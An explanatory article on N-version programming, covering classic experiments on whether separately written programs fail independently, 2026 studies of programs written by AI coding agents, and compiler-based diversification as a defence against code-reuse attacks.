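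Finally, the critics claimed that their own experiments had come out differently. In UCLA's flight-control experiment, six teams wrote the program in six languages. The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of which was identical, and later testing found five more faults, including another identical pair. But the researchers had not measured how often the versions failed together, so these counts could not show independence. Knight and Leveson added that earlier UCLA experiments had reported failure rates of 0.10 and 0.20 for groups of three, compared with 0.00004 in Knight and Leveson's own experiment. That comparison is rather unfair, as they partly admitted, because at least one of the UCLA experiments may have deliberately used difficult inputs.

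Bishop's review supports both sides to some extent. He credits Knight and Leveson with showing that nobody can assume versions fail independently, but he thinks their task may have been close to a worst case, because its logic hides many errors and then reveals several at once. He also finds that the stricter method reduced shared faults. In a later experiment by Lyu and a colleague, 7 of 12 versions had no known faults after a first acceptance test, and 11 had none after a second. Better development therefore makes two versions less likely to fail together. It also improves each program, which leaves fewer errors for the vote to correct.

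Avižienis objected to the word "experiment" because, he said, nobody could repeat the procedure. But Knight and Leveson had published their specification and method. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used that specification to repeat the test with programs written by AI.

### The NASA four-university study

In 1985 NASA began a larger experiment at four universities. Twenty teams of graduate students wrote programs that estimate the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the results. Knight and his critic Kelly both co-wrote the paper.

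The programs went through far more testing than in the 1986 experiment, including a certification stage of 1,196 tests. Researchers then ran them on 920,746 inputs that simulated real use. The versions again did not fail independently, and up to eight failed on the same input.

Littlewood and colleagues (2000) give failure rates for six situations, defined by how many sensors had already failed and whether another failed during the test. The last column in this table applies the voting formula to the average single version.

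| Sensors already failed | Another fails during the test | Failures per million, single version | Failures per million, three versions | Prediction under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 73 | 17 | 0.02 |
| 0 | Yes | 472 | 140 | 0.7 |
| 1 | No | 38 | 18 | 0.004 |
| 1 | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 122 |
| 2 | No | 83 | 17 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 2,462 |

Voting among three versions reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64. It helped least where single versions were already very reliable, although it should have helped most there if versions failed independently. In those situations, groups of three failed hundreds or thousands of times as often as independence predicts.

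The two rows in which the prediction is about right are weak evidence that the versions failed independently. The formula assumes that all versions are equally reliable, so it overestimates the failures of independent triples when a few bad versions account for most of the errors. That may have happened here. Cai, Lyu and Vouk report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005) that one fault in one version caused more than half of all the failures.

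The NASA study is a useful confirmation because one of the critics took part and the task was different. It is less clear evidence that isolated programmers make the same mistakes of their own accord, because some of the shared faults came from the specification. The original specification contained errors and ambiguities, and Bishop reports that each team asked an average of 150 questions about it. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults in their own experiment came from the specification.

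### The same task with a better specification

In 2002, 34 teams of students in Hong Kong wrote programs for the NASA task from a corrected specification. The programs had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests. Cai and colleagues then ran the programs on 100,000 random inputs, and 30 of the 34 never failed. Two versions failed together on 57 inputs, and no input made three or more fail.

If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 63 coincident failures, close to the actual total of 57. But failures within individual pairs were not independent. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, compared with about 17 expected, and the two differences happened to cancel out in the total.

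Cai and colleagues estimated that three versions were 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one. This is too high because they assumed that a group of three is 11 times as reliable as a pair, when two versions that fail together can defeat the vote whatever the third does. Counting the triples that contain a failing pair gives an average of 0.3 failures in 100,000 inputs, compared with 139 for a single version. That is still about a 450-fold improvement, much larger than in the 1986 experiment. The clearer specification and stricter testing probably helped, as the critics would have expected. Cai and colleagues also thought students had become better at avoiding common mistakes such as dividing by zero.

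### Whether separate versions are worth the money

None of these experiments shows that three versions are more reliable than one program developed with three times the effort. The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that they are, because the best available single program is less reliable than three ordinary ones with a vote. He expected the advantage of voting to grow as versions improved. Littlewood and colleagues (2000) found some support for this in the 1986 data but the opposite trend in NASA's, and concluded that nobody can predict which trend a new project will follow.

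Airbus used separately written software in the A320, A330 and A340, although their certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against this approach for the 777. Keeping the versions separate would have meant restricting conversations between the software engineers and the engineers who designed the rest of the aircraft, and Boeing relied on those conversations to catch mistakes in the requirements.

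## Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson's students worked alone, yet their programs often failed on the same inputs. A simple explanation is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so many programmers get them wrong. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled this idea mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They used the model to prove that even perfectly isolated authors write programs that tend to fail together, unless every input is equally difficult.

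### The effect of uneven difficulty

People could write many different programs from one specification. For any input *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of these possible programs that fail on it, which later researchers call the difficulty of *x*. Commissioning a version amounts to picking one of the programs at random, so θ(*x*) is also the chance that the version fails on *x*.

Eckhardt and Lee call two versions independently designed if each is a separate random pick. This is the ideal case, in which neither author influences the other. Both versions then fail on a particular input *x* with probability θ(*x*)².

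In use, though, nobody knows which input will come next. The model therefore averages over all inputs according to how often each occurs (an attacker, who chooses the input, is a different case). If E stands for this average, a single version fails with probability E[θ], and two versions both fail with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability of coincident failure if failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. This variance is zero if all the inputs that occur in use are equally difficult, and positive otherwise, so any variation in difficulty makes coincident failures more common than they would be under independence.

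Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs each make 10 per cent of versions fail, and that the other inputs cause no failures. A single version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs. Two versions both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, which is a hundred times the 0.000001 expected if their failures were independent. If one version has failed, the input must be one of the difficult 1 per cent, so the other version has a 10 per cent chance of failing too, instead of 0.1 per cent.

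The next table compares this example with two others in which single versions are equally reliable. The figures are average failures per million inputs.

| Difficulty of the inputs | One version fails | Both of two fail | Most of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input makes 0.1% of versions fail | 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 1% of inputs make 10% of versions fail | 1,000 | 100 | 280 |
| 0.1% of inputs make all versions fail | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

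Failures are equally rare in all three cases, but they are independent only in the first. Testing versions individually cannot distinguish between these cases, because it measures the average difficulty and not how much it varies from input to input.

In the model, authors are already perfectly isolated and their failures still correlate. This also undermines the hope of Knight and Leveson's critics that stricter isolation would have made the failures independent. A clearer specification or better training can still help by making the difficult inputs easier.

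Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how difficult different inputs were, so they tried several invented patterns. In one, about 99 per cent of inputs caused no failures, and no input made more than 10 per cent of versions fail. Under this pattern, a vote among five versions would reduce failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if versions failed independently. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion would take seventeen versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

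Adding versions and taking a majority vote can make a system more likely to fail on inputs that most programmers get wrong. If 60 per cent of versions fail on an input, a majority of three fails on it 65 per cent of the time, and the failure rate approaches 100 per cent as more versions are added. Eckhardt and Lee thought such an extreme case unlikely.

### How a program's logic can make failures coincide

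Bishop describes a cause of difficulty other than the way programmers think. Researchers found it while studying programs for a simple nuclear reactor protection system, which teams in England, Norway and Finland had written separately. In a follow-up experiment, researchers switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the programs and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together.

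Some apparently unrelated faults caused many coincident failures. The programs answered "yes" if any one of several conditions was true, so a mistake in one condition usually didn't affect the answer. It did so only when all the other conditions were false, and on those inputs a mistake in another program affected that program's answer too.

Suppose that all the other conditions are false for a proportion *P* of inputs, and that the two programs make unrelated internal errors at rates *a* and *b*. The programs then fail visibly at rates *aP* and *bP*, and both fail visibly on the same input at rate *abP*. If their visible failures were independent, that rate would be *abP*², so coincident failures are 1/*P* times as common as independence predicts. If *P* is 1 per cent, they are a hundred times as common, as in the earlier example. Programs often contain logic of this kind, so their authors'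 mistakes can be unrelated and still cause failures on the same inputs.

### Making the authors work differently

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the authors work under the same conditions. A project could instead require different programming languages, design methods or tests, in the hope that what is difficult for one team is easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. An input now has one difficulty, θ_A(*x*), for programs written by method A and another, θ_B(*x*), for programs written by method B. One version of each kind will both fail on *x* with probability θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*). Averaged over all inputs, this is

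E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties. It is positive if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions written by different methods could in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

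In the earlier example, suppose that each method has its own set of difficult inputs, making up 1 per cent of the total. If the two sets have no inputs in common, two versions written by different methods never fail together. If half the difficult inputs are the same, both versions fail on 0.00005 of inputs. That is half the rate for two versions written by the same method, but fifty times the rate expected if they failed independently. The rate would fall to that level only if the two sets had just 1 per cent of their inputs in common.

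There is little evidence that real projects achieve this. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, according to Littlewood and colleagues, who call the experiment "rather a contrived" case. The reactor study also found some pairs of faults that coincided much less often than chance. One program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, and because the correct answer was always 1 or 0, both could not be wrong on the same input. But these were individual faults in unfinished programs, and nobody had planned for them to fail on different inputs.

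A weaker benefit is more plausible. If two methods are equally good, using both should be better on average than using one twice, because different methods will rarely make exactly the same inputs difficult. The gain may be small, and it disappears if the second method produces much worse programs.

When three versions vote on the output, writing them by different methods can make the system fail on more inputs. Suppose that programs written by method A always fail on inputs 1 and 2, those by method B on 2 and 3, and those by method C on 1 and 3. A system of three versions written by method A fails on two inputs, while a system with one version from each method fails on all three, because two of its versions fail on each input.

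### Three ordinary programs or one good one

Hatton (1997), in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, argued that extra versions are a good use of money even though they do not fail independently. He compared how much failures fall with voting and with the best development methods applied to a single program. If voting reduces failures 19-fold, as it did on average in Knight and Leveson's experiment, tripling the effort on one program is the better choice only if it makes the program more than 19 times as reliable. Hatton concluded that even the best methods of the time fell short, and that the advantage of voting would grow as versions improved.

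Critics at City University in London objected mainly to Hatton's prediction that the advantage would grow. Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, argued that Hatton had taken the size of the gain from one experiment and calculated its growth by assuming independent failures, without explaining why real projects should behave that way. They proposed a model based on the mistakes that programmers might make.

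Suppose a mistake has probability *p* of remaining in a finished version and causes failures on a proportion *q* of inputs. It adds *pq* to the average failure rate of a single version. Two separately written versions both contain it with probability *p*², so it adds only *p*²*q* to the rate at which both fail. A second version therefore protects well only against rare mistakes.

If no mistake has more than a 10 per cent chance of remaining in a version, a pair of versions fails on average at most a tenth as often as a single one. This applies when one working version is enough, as in a reactor that either of two programs can shut down. It also assumes that different mistakes affect different inputs, which Brilliant and colleagues found is not always true. A safer method is to estimate the chance that a version fails, for any reason, on the most difficult input. In this section's first example,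 that chance is 10 per cent, and adding a second version reduces failures exactly tenfold.

In this model, better development can either increase or reduce the gain from a second version. Suppose two possible mistakes affect the same number of inputs, and one has a 50 per cent chance of remaining and the other a 10 per cent chance. A second version then reduces failures by a factor of 2.3. Halving both chances doubles the factor to 4.6, as Hatton would expect. But if better testing eliminates only the rarer mistake, the factor falls to 2, because the remaining mistake is the one both versions are more likely to contain. Popov and Strigini's summary of a related calculation states the opposite, but their formula gives the same result. They considered it hardly realistic to assume that better methods reduce all mistakes in the same proportion.

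The opposite trends in Knight and Leveson's data and NASA's are inconclusive, and Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to measure them. They still call Hatton's general claim "not trustworthy". This is a reason to doubt his forecast, but it does not prove that one good program is the better choice.

According to Lee Pike's blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha asked in 2001 whether a team with limited time and money should build one reliable program or build three and put their outputs to a vote, and he almost always favoured the single program.

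The disagreement largely depends on how much more reliable a program becomes with extra work. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each further improvement is harder. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the discovered faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. More testing is a good use of money while a program still has faults that are easy to find, but it removes faults as rare as those very slowly. Hatton's case is therefore strongest for programs that are already well tested.

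### Programs from an online judge

Earlier experiments used at most several dozen versions, usually written for a single task, so they could not show whether the gain from diversity is similar across tasks. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008), a doctoral thesis at City University, used more than 2.5 million programs written for about 1,500 problems. People around the world had submitted the programs to the Online Judge, a website at the University of Valladolid in Spain that sets programming problems and automatically checks the answers. Most of these people were probably university students.

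For most of the problems he analysed, van der Meulen ran the programs on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs and checked their answers against those of a correct program. He calculated how often both programs in a pair would fail on the same input. For reliable programs, adding a second version reduced undetected failures about a hundredfold on average. Unreliable programs failed almost independently.

Independence did not make the unreliable pairs more useful. If two independent programs each fail on 20 per cent of inputs, both fail on 4 per cent, a fivefold improvement. If each failed on 1 input in 10,000, independence would predict a 10,000-fold improvement. Even a hundredfold improvement, though far below that prediction, would be much larger than fivefold. A plausible explanation for the unreliable pairs' independence is that poor programs contain many different mistakes, while good programs fail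 mostly on a few difficult inputs.

Pairs of programs written in different languages did better than pairs in the same language, but only slightly when the languages were C, C++ and Pascal. These languages have much in common, so the result does not rule out a larger benefit from more radical differences. Van der Meulen also tested run-time checks, in which a program tests whether its own results are plausible. They helped much less than a second version, and less consistently, because a check works only if it happens to match the mistake the programmer made.

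The number and variety of the problems make this the broadest evidence that a second version helps. But the programs were small, and van der Meulen knew little about the authors and could not control how they worked. Authors also corrected their programs in an unusual way, by resubmitting them after the website reported little more than that the answer was wrong. A hundredfold gain on such exercises may not carry over to a large industrial program.

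### The cost of extra versions

Developing two versions can cost more or less than twice as much as developing one. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a project pays for coding each version but for writing the requirements only once. Comparing the versions' outputs can also make testing them less work. But the specification has to be clearer, the teams need coordinating, and someone has to design the part of the system that compares or combines the results.

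Littlewood and colleagues also cite a 1985 experiment with professional programmers, in which a second version prevented about 70 per cent of the failures that the main program would have caused alone. Even at double the price, this could be good value if more work on the main program would have removed fewer failures. The second version did not need all the functions of the main program, which would have made it cheaper.

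The money for extra versions might be better spent elsewhere in the system, since they do not protect against a wrong specification. Where engineers can provide it, Bishop prefers protection that works on a different principle, such as a separate safety system that measures something else. He considers separately written versions reasonable where no such alternative exists and the requirements are well understood, as in railway signalling.

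Language models have since made programs much cheaper to write, which weakens the old objection that *N* versions cost about *N* times as much. The Shape of Code reports that people have begun to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. However, lower costs do not make the difficult inputs easier to handle correctly.

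## Whether programs written by different AI models fail independently

A coding agent is an AI system that can write, run and correct programs with little human help. Agents make extra versions of a program cheap to produce, so the value of design diversity again depends mainly on whether the versions fail on the same inputs. Different agents work separately, but their models were trained on much of the same published code. Three studies in the summer of 2026 measured how often programs written by different agents fail on the same inputs.

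### The 1986 experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). The agents used 23 models in total, and each model tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts. Forty-eight attempts produced a program that passed the same kind of acceptance test as in 1986. In 12 of the other 21, the agent did not produce the required program, and only 4 programs were rejected for wrong answers.

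The researchers ran the 48 versions on one million random inputs. Twenty-seven versions (56 per cent) never failed, compared with 6 of the 27 student programs (22 per cent). The new paper reports that 24 of the student programs failed at least once, but the original table shows 21.

Two or more AI versions failed together on 429 inputs, but only about 115 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. Chance cannot explain the difference (*z* = 29.2). The worst version failed 10,469 times, which greatly increased the number of coincident failures expected by chance. The 17 Rust versions had no such outlier and produced 419 coincident failures, compared with 5 expected under independence.

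Most of the coincident failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the program's conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. If two points are 10 units apart and the third is 1 unit above their midpoint, the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A version with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

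The paper attributes most errors to weaknesses in the specification in its introduction, but its analysis describes the circle mistake as a programming shortcut. Ambiguity in the specification did cause a smaller group of failures. It was unclear which of two angles to compare, and the choice affected the answer in very close cases because the programs compared numbers with limited precision.

### How one shared mistake limited the vote

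Ron, Baudry and Monperrus then formed every possible group of three versions, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

One shared mistake can account for nearly all the failures that remained. Suppose that 18 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote goes wrong on those inputs whenever at least two of the three versions come from the 18:

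- There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18, and 30 other versions that could complete the group, which gives 4,590 groups.
- Another 816 groups consist entirely of versions from the 18.

That makes 5,406 groups, and the paper reports that 5,452 failed at least once. If two of the remaining versions fail together on 10 further inputs, that would account for the 46 extra groups, one for each of the 46 versions that could join the pair. On these assumptions the average group fails 130.99 times, which is the published figure.

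Other published totals also fit. No group failed more than 419 times, and 419 plus 10 gives the 429 coincident failures. The versions that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Sixteen identical records would produce 120 such pairs, and the two versions with 10 failures would add one more. The Shape of Code gives slightly higher counts for the individual languages, between 424 and 426, so the exact number of inputs is less certain than the pattern.

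Voting therefore removed almost every failure except those caused by the circle mistake, which it barely reduced. On the 419 inputs, which are difficult in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, 18 of the 48 versions (38 per cent) and 31 per cent of the groups gave wrong results.

As in 1986, much of the average improvement came from outvoting one bad program. The worst version caused more than half of all single-version failures. Without it, the averages would be about 173 failures for a single version and 123 for a group of three, a reduction of less than a third.

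Individually, the AI versions failed less often than the students' programs, which failed about 700 times in a million on average. But groups of three student programs failed about 37 times in a million, compared with 131 for the AI groups. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random inputs. The Shape of Code also points out that people in later experiments made fewer errors than the 1986 students, so the AI versions' lower individual failure rate does not show that models write more reliable programs than professionals.

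### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single task may contain an unusual trap. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for the models. Twelve models wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, following three kinds of instructions: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem.

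Two programs that solved the same problem incorrectly tended to fail on the same tests. On ordinary inputs, 66 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72 per cent did.

To measure how this affected voting, the researchers divided the gain in reliability from voting by the gain that independent failures would have produced. A result of 1 means voting helped as much as it would have if failures were independent, and 0 means it did not help.

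| Versions in the group | Share of the gain, three versions | Share of the gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same instructions | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different instructions | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, using different languages helped a little, and using different instructions hardly mattered. Some combinations of models were much better than others. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models but tended to repeat their own failures when asked again.

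Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These figures are hard to interpret because Nogueira and colleagues define reliability as passing every test for a problem, but according to their other counts, only 68 per cent of the programs they kept did so. Averaging over problems may explain part of the discrepancy.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying mistake. In one problem about connected regions on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they used only overall quantities, such as the grid's size, and ignored how the values were arranged. The researchers call this an illusion of diversity, but it is still useful for voting, because programs with the same mistake can outvote one another's errors if they fail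 on different inputs.

The models were mostly small or old by 2026 standards, and contest problems from 2021 may have been in their training data. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and still found strong correlation, though on only one task.

### Why the two papers reach different verdicts

Two studies of N-version programming with AI models differ less in their results than in their conclusions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recommend using the technique with AI agents, while Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models are not independent enough for it.

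In the repeated 1986 experiment, 56 per cent of single versions and 68 per cent of voting groups of three never failed. Based on the reconstructed failure counts, an estimated 89 per cent of groups would never have failed if the versions had failed independently. Voting achieved about 0.37 of the gain expected under independence, slightly less than the 0.43 that Nogueira and colleagues found.

The papers differ mainly in what they compare the vote with. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus compare it with an average version, and the vote is clearly better. Nogueira and colleagues also compare it with the best single model, GPT-OSS, and no combination of models exceeded its reliability of 0.98. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 versions never failed, including all 11 that Codex produced, so voting could not have improved on those either.

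Someone who knows which model is best for a task should therefore start with that model. Extra versions are more useful when the best model is unknown, or as a check during testing. A vote gives the right answer only if most versions are right, but a developer who compares outputs can notice a mistake as long as one version disagrees. On the 419 inputs that caused most of the trouble, 30 versions gave different results from the 18 with the circle mistake. Investigating one of those disagreements could have led developers to correct all 18.

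Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, tested ten models and found that selecting code by consensus leads to a "popularity trap", which favours common but incorrect code. Selecting for diversity worked much better.

### Pairing human and AI programs

People might make different mistakes from AI models. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, using three tasks from the Online Judge, the website that van der Meulen had used. They compared programs by 14 models with programs that people had submitted before AI tools were common. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed, instead of taking a vote.

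Pairs of AI-written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and so did pairs of human-written programs. Pairs with one program of each kind usually did better than pairs of the same kind. On a task called Factovisors, among programs that failed on 1 input in 100,000 on average, adding a second program reduced failures 212-fold when both were human-written, 119-fold when both were AI-written and 407-fold when there was one of each. The reduction would have been 100,000-fold if the programs had failed independently.

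In another task, the program receives two numbers and examines the range between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, about 43 per cent of human programs failed, but only 2.5 per cent of programs by commercial AI models did. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 inputs, so many people probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. The models may have avoided this mistake because people had discussed the task online for years.

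Some of the study's largest gains are unreliable. For C++ programs that failed on only 1 input in 10 million on average, Almeida and colleagues report a 3,850-fold improvement for AI pairs and a 1,427-fold improvement for human pairs. To reach such low averages, they removed nearly all the faulty programs and kept the perfect ones (3,848 by AI and 2,853 by people). One remaining faulty AI program, and two human programs that failed on the same inputs, would produce almost exactly these results, so the comparison seems to depend on three programs.

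The same problem affects their finding that different programming languages greatly reduce shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues found only a small benefit across many more problems. The repeated 1986 experiment had 146 pairs of versions in different languages in which both versions failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two versions failed on identical inputs.

### Rewriting programs that already exist

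An AI model can also produce variants from an existing program rather than a specification. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool for this, also called Galápagos, built to protect programs against compiler errors. The researchers asked one model, GPT-4o, to rewrite 30 short C functions from projects such as OpenSSL and FFmpeg, in either C or Go. A separate tool then tried to prove that each rewritten function always gave the same results as the original. It succeeded for 170 of the 600 variants, according to the paper's detailed results, although the figure in the introduction is 234.

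Galápagos runs several variants together and stops the program if their results differ. In tests with three known faults in the Clang compiler, the original function silently gave a wrong answer, while the combined program stopped. But the variants provably behave like the original, so they reproduce the programmer's mistakes, a usual limitation of automated diversification.

In *PatchyBFT*, Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026) allowed the models to depart from the original. They worked on systems like the four-server service that Garcia and colleagues imagined, in which the servers keep copies of the same data and must agree on every change. The researchers asked several models to rewrite individual functions and correct any mistakes they noticed. They rejected rewrites that failed tests, resembled the original too closely or compiled to the same machine code. About 6.5 per cent of the rewrites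 by open models passed every check, compared with 19.4 per cent of those by a commercial model. In the best case, the researchers could vary 65 per cent of the code.

In a small trial, the models removed three real flaws without being told about them. One of these flaws, which had never been published, let one server impersonate another. Removing flaws this way is an advantage over Galápagos, but the models can also introduce flaws, and a rewritten function that passes the tests may still be wrong.

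### What the reliability tests leave open about security

Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show their variants have independent faults. They checked that the code differed and estimated the risk of an attack under various assumed degrees of independence. In one calculation, an attacker can exploit 3.7 per cent of flaws, and the system remains protected even if a tenth of the rewritten functions contain new faults, provided those faults are at least 90 per cent independent. The other 2026 studies give little reason to expect so much independence, although they did not measure it for this kind of program.

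Those studies counted wrong answers on random inputs or prepared tests. An error in a calculation about a circle does not let an attacker take over a computer. A program that passes a million random tests may also still have a flaw that only a carefully constructed input would trigger. None of the researchers wrote an exploit for one AI-written version and tried it on the others.

The tasks were also small and self-contained, and none required a program to check passwords, handle messages from strangers or choose an encryption library. Two models could write very different code for one of those jobs and still pick the same library, as the makers of competing web servers did with OpenSSL.

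## Using a compiler to make every copy different

A compiler can turn one program into millions of variants, while separate teams or AI models might write a few dozen versions. This automated diversification leaves the programmers' mistakes in place but is meant to make them harder to exploit.

### From program evolution to the app store

Fred Cohen, known for his early research on computer viruses, thought that attacks often succeed because attackers keep changing their methods while defences stay the same. In *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution* (1993), he proposed automatically producing equivalent programs. He counted two programs as equivalent if the same inputs always led to the same outputs, even if one was slower or larger. He expected this to make attacks more trouble than they were worth, but not impossible.

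The first practical test came four years later. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) observed in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* that programming languages leave many details open, such as where a program keeps its variables, and that compilers nearly always settle them the same way. They argued that compilers should make these arbitrary choices at random.

Forrest and colleagues modified a widely used compiler, gcc, to add between 8 and 64 bytes of unused space whenever a program set aside more than 16 bytes for temporary data. This changed the distance between a buffer and the return address, which an attacker has to know to overwrite the address correctly. A published attack on Linux's printing program stopped working, and two test programs ran at practically the same speed as before. But there were only eight possible amounts of padding, and the attacker's own code was still in a predictable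 place. The researchers acknowledged the second weakness and planned to randomise the code's location too.

They also thought it would be expensive to produce a unique program file for every machine, and expected changes made late, for example when a program loads, to be cheaper. By 2010 Michael Franz, of the University of California, Irvine, thought that unique files had become affordable. Franz, in *E unibus pluram*, proposed an app store with a "multicompiler" that would build a different copy for each download. He gave four reasons why this had become practical:

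- People now downloaded software instead of buying it on mass-produced discs.
- Compilers had become so reliable that a company could test one representative copy instead of all of them.
- Companies could rent computing power by the hour.
- Many computers were fast enough for users to accept a small slowdown in return for better security.

Building the Firefox browser took about half an hour on a rented server, which Franz priced at 9 cents. In *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity* (2015), Homescu, Jackson and colleagues reduced the cost to between 0.7 and 1.4 cents at April 2013 prices by using spare capacity that Amazon sold cheaply and reusing the results of the early stages of compilation, which are the same for every copy.

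Sudden demand would still be a problem. Firefox 4 had more than 7 million downloads in its first 24 hours. Unique copies would have cost about $49,000 at 0.7 cents each, but building them all in a day would have taken about 114,000 of those servers running non-stop. That demand would probably also have raised the price of spare capacity. Homescu and colleagues therefore planned to build copies in advance, and estimated that storing a million copies would cost $103 a day.

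### Why code-reuse attacks need exact positions

In a code-reuse attack, the attacker supplies the addresses of code already in the target program instead of new code. The usual method relies on the return instruction, which makes the processor fetch an address from the stack and jump to it. The stack is the part of memory where a program keeps temporary data and return addresses. A short piece of code that ends in a return is called a gadget. If an attacker fills the stack with the addresses of gadgets, the return at the end of each one makes the processor jump to the next.

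Hovav Shacham showed in 2007 that any sufficiently large program contains enough gadgets to perform any computation. Attackers usually need only a few gadgets to switch off the protection that stops the processor from running data as code.

Some gadgets appear in the compiler's output by accident. On the processors in most PCs, instructions vary in length and have no gaps between them, so a processor that starts in the middle of one reads different instructions, much as someone who skips the first two letters of "notable" reads "table".

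If every customer has the same file, an attacker can look up the gadgets' positions in their own copy. Loading the program at a random address does not change the distances between the gadgets.

### What the compiler changes

The following table shows a five-line program that adds postage to a price, and two variants of it. R1 to R4 are registers, the small stores inside a processor that hold the values it is working on. For simplicity, each instruction occupies one address.

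| Address | Original | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Load price into R1 | Load postage into R2 | Load price into R3 |
| 101 | Load postage into R2 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 102 | Add R2 to R1 | Load price into R1 | Load postage into R4 |
| 103 | Store R1 as total | Add R2 to R1 | Change the sign of R4 |
| 104 | Return | Do nothing | Subtract R4 from R3 |
| 105 | | Store R1 as total | Store R3 as total |
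| 106 | | Return | Return |

With a price of 20 and postage of 3, all three programs store 23. Variant A loads the two values in the opposite order and contains two do-nothing instructions. Variant B uses different registers and subtracts −3 instead of adding 3.

Suppose an attacker wants to use the original's last two instructions to write a chosen value from R1 into memory. The exploit jumps to address 103. In variant A, the processor first adds R2, so it probably writes the wrong value. In variant B, the processor stores R3, which the attacker has not set.

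Do-nothing instructions do not always stop an attack. An exploit that jumped to address 104 in variant A would still work, because the processor would do nothing for one step and then run the two instructions the attacker wanted. Homescu and colleagues count such a gadget as surviving.

Compilers can also put a program's functions in any order, or shuffle the blocks within a function and add jumps so that the blocks still run in the right sequence. Forrest and colleagues expected shuffling blocks to slow programs considerably, because compilers place blocks carefully for speed. On the stack, a compiler can add padding, change the order of variables, or put each function's data in a random place instead of next to the previous function's.

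These changes do not all add the same amount of variety. Larsen and colleagues point out that a compiler can always insert another do-nothing instruction, but it can substitute equivalent instructions only where the program contains suitable ones. If only a few functions contain them, the variants made by substitution will be nearly identical.

A more radical change is to encode the whole program with a secret key and decode each instruction just before it runs. This can give every machine its own instruction set, as Geer suggested in the monoculture dispute. Code that an attacker adds without knowing the key decodes to nonsense. But decoding in software can be very slow. In figures collected by Larsen and colleagues, one system made a mail server take about 21 times as long, and another slowed a web server by 62 per cent.

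### How many gadgets survive

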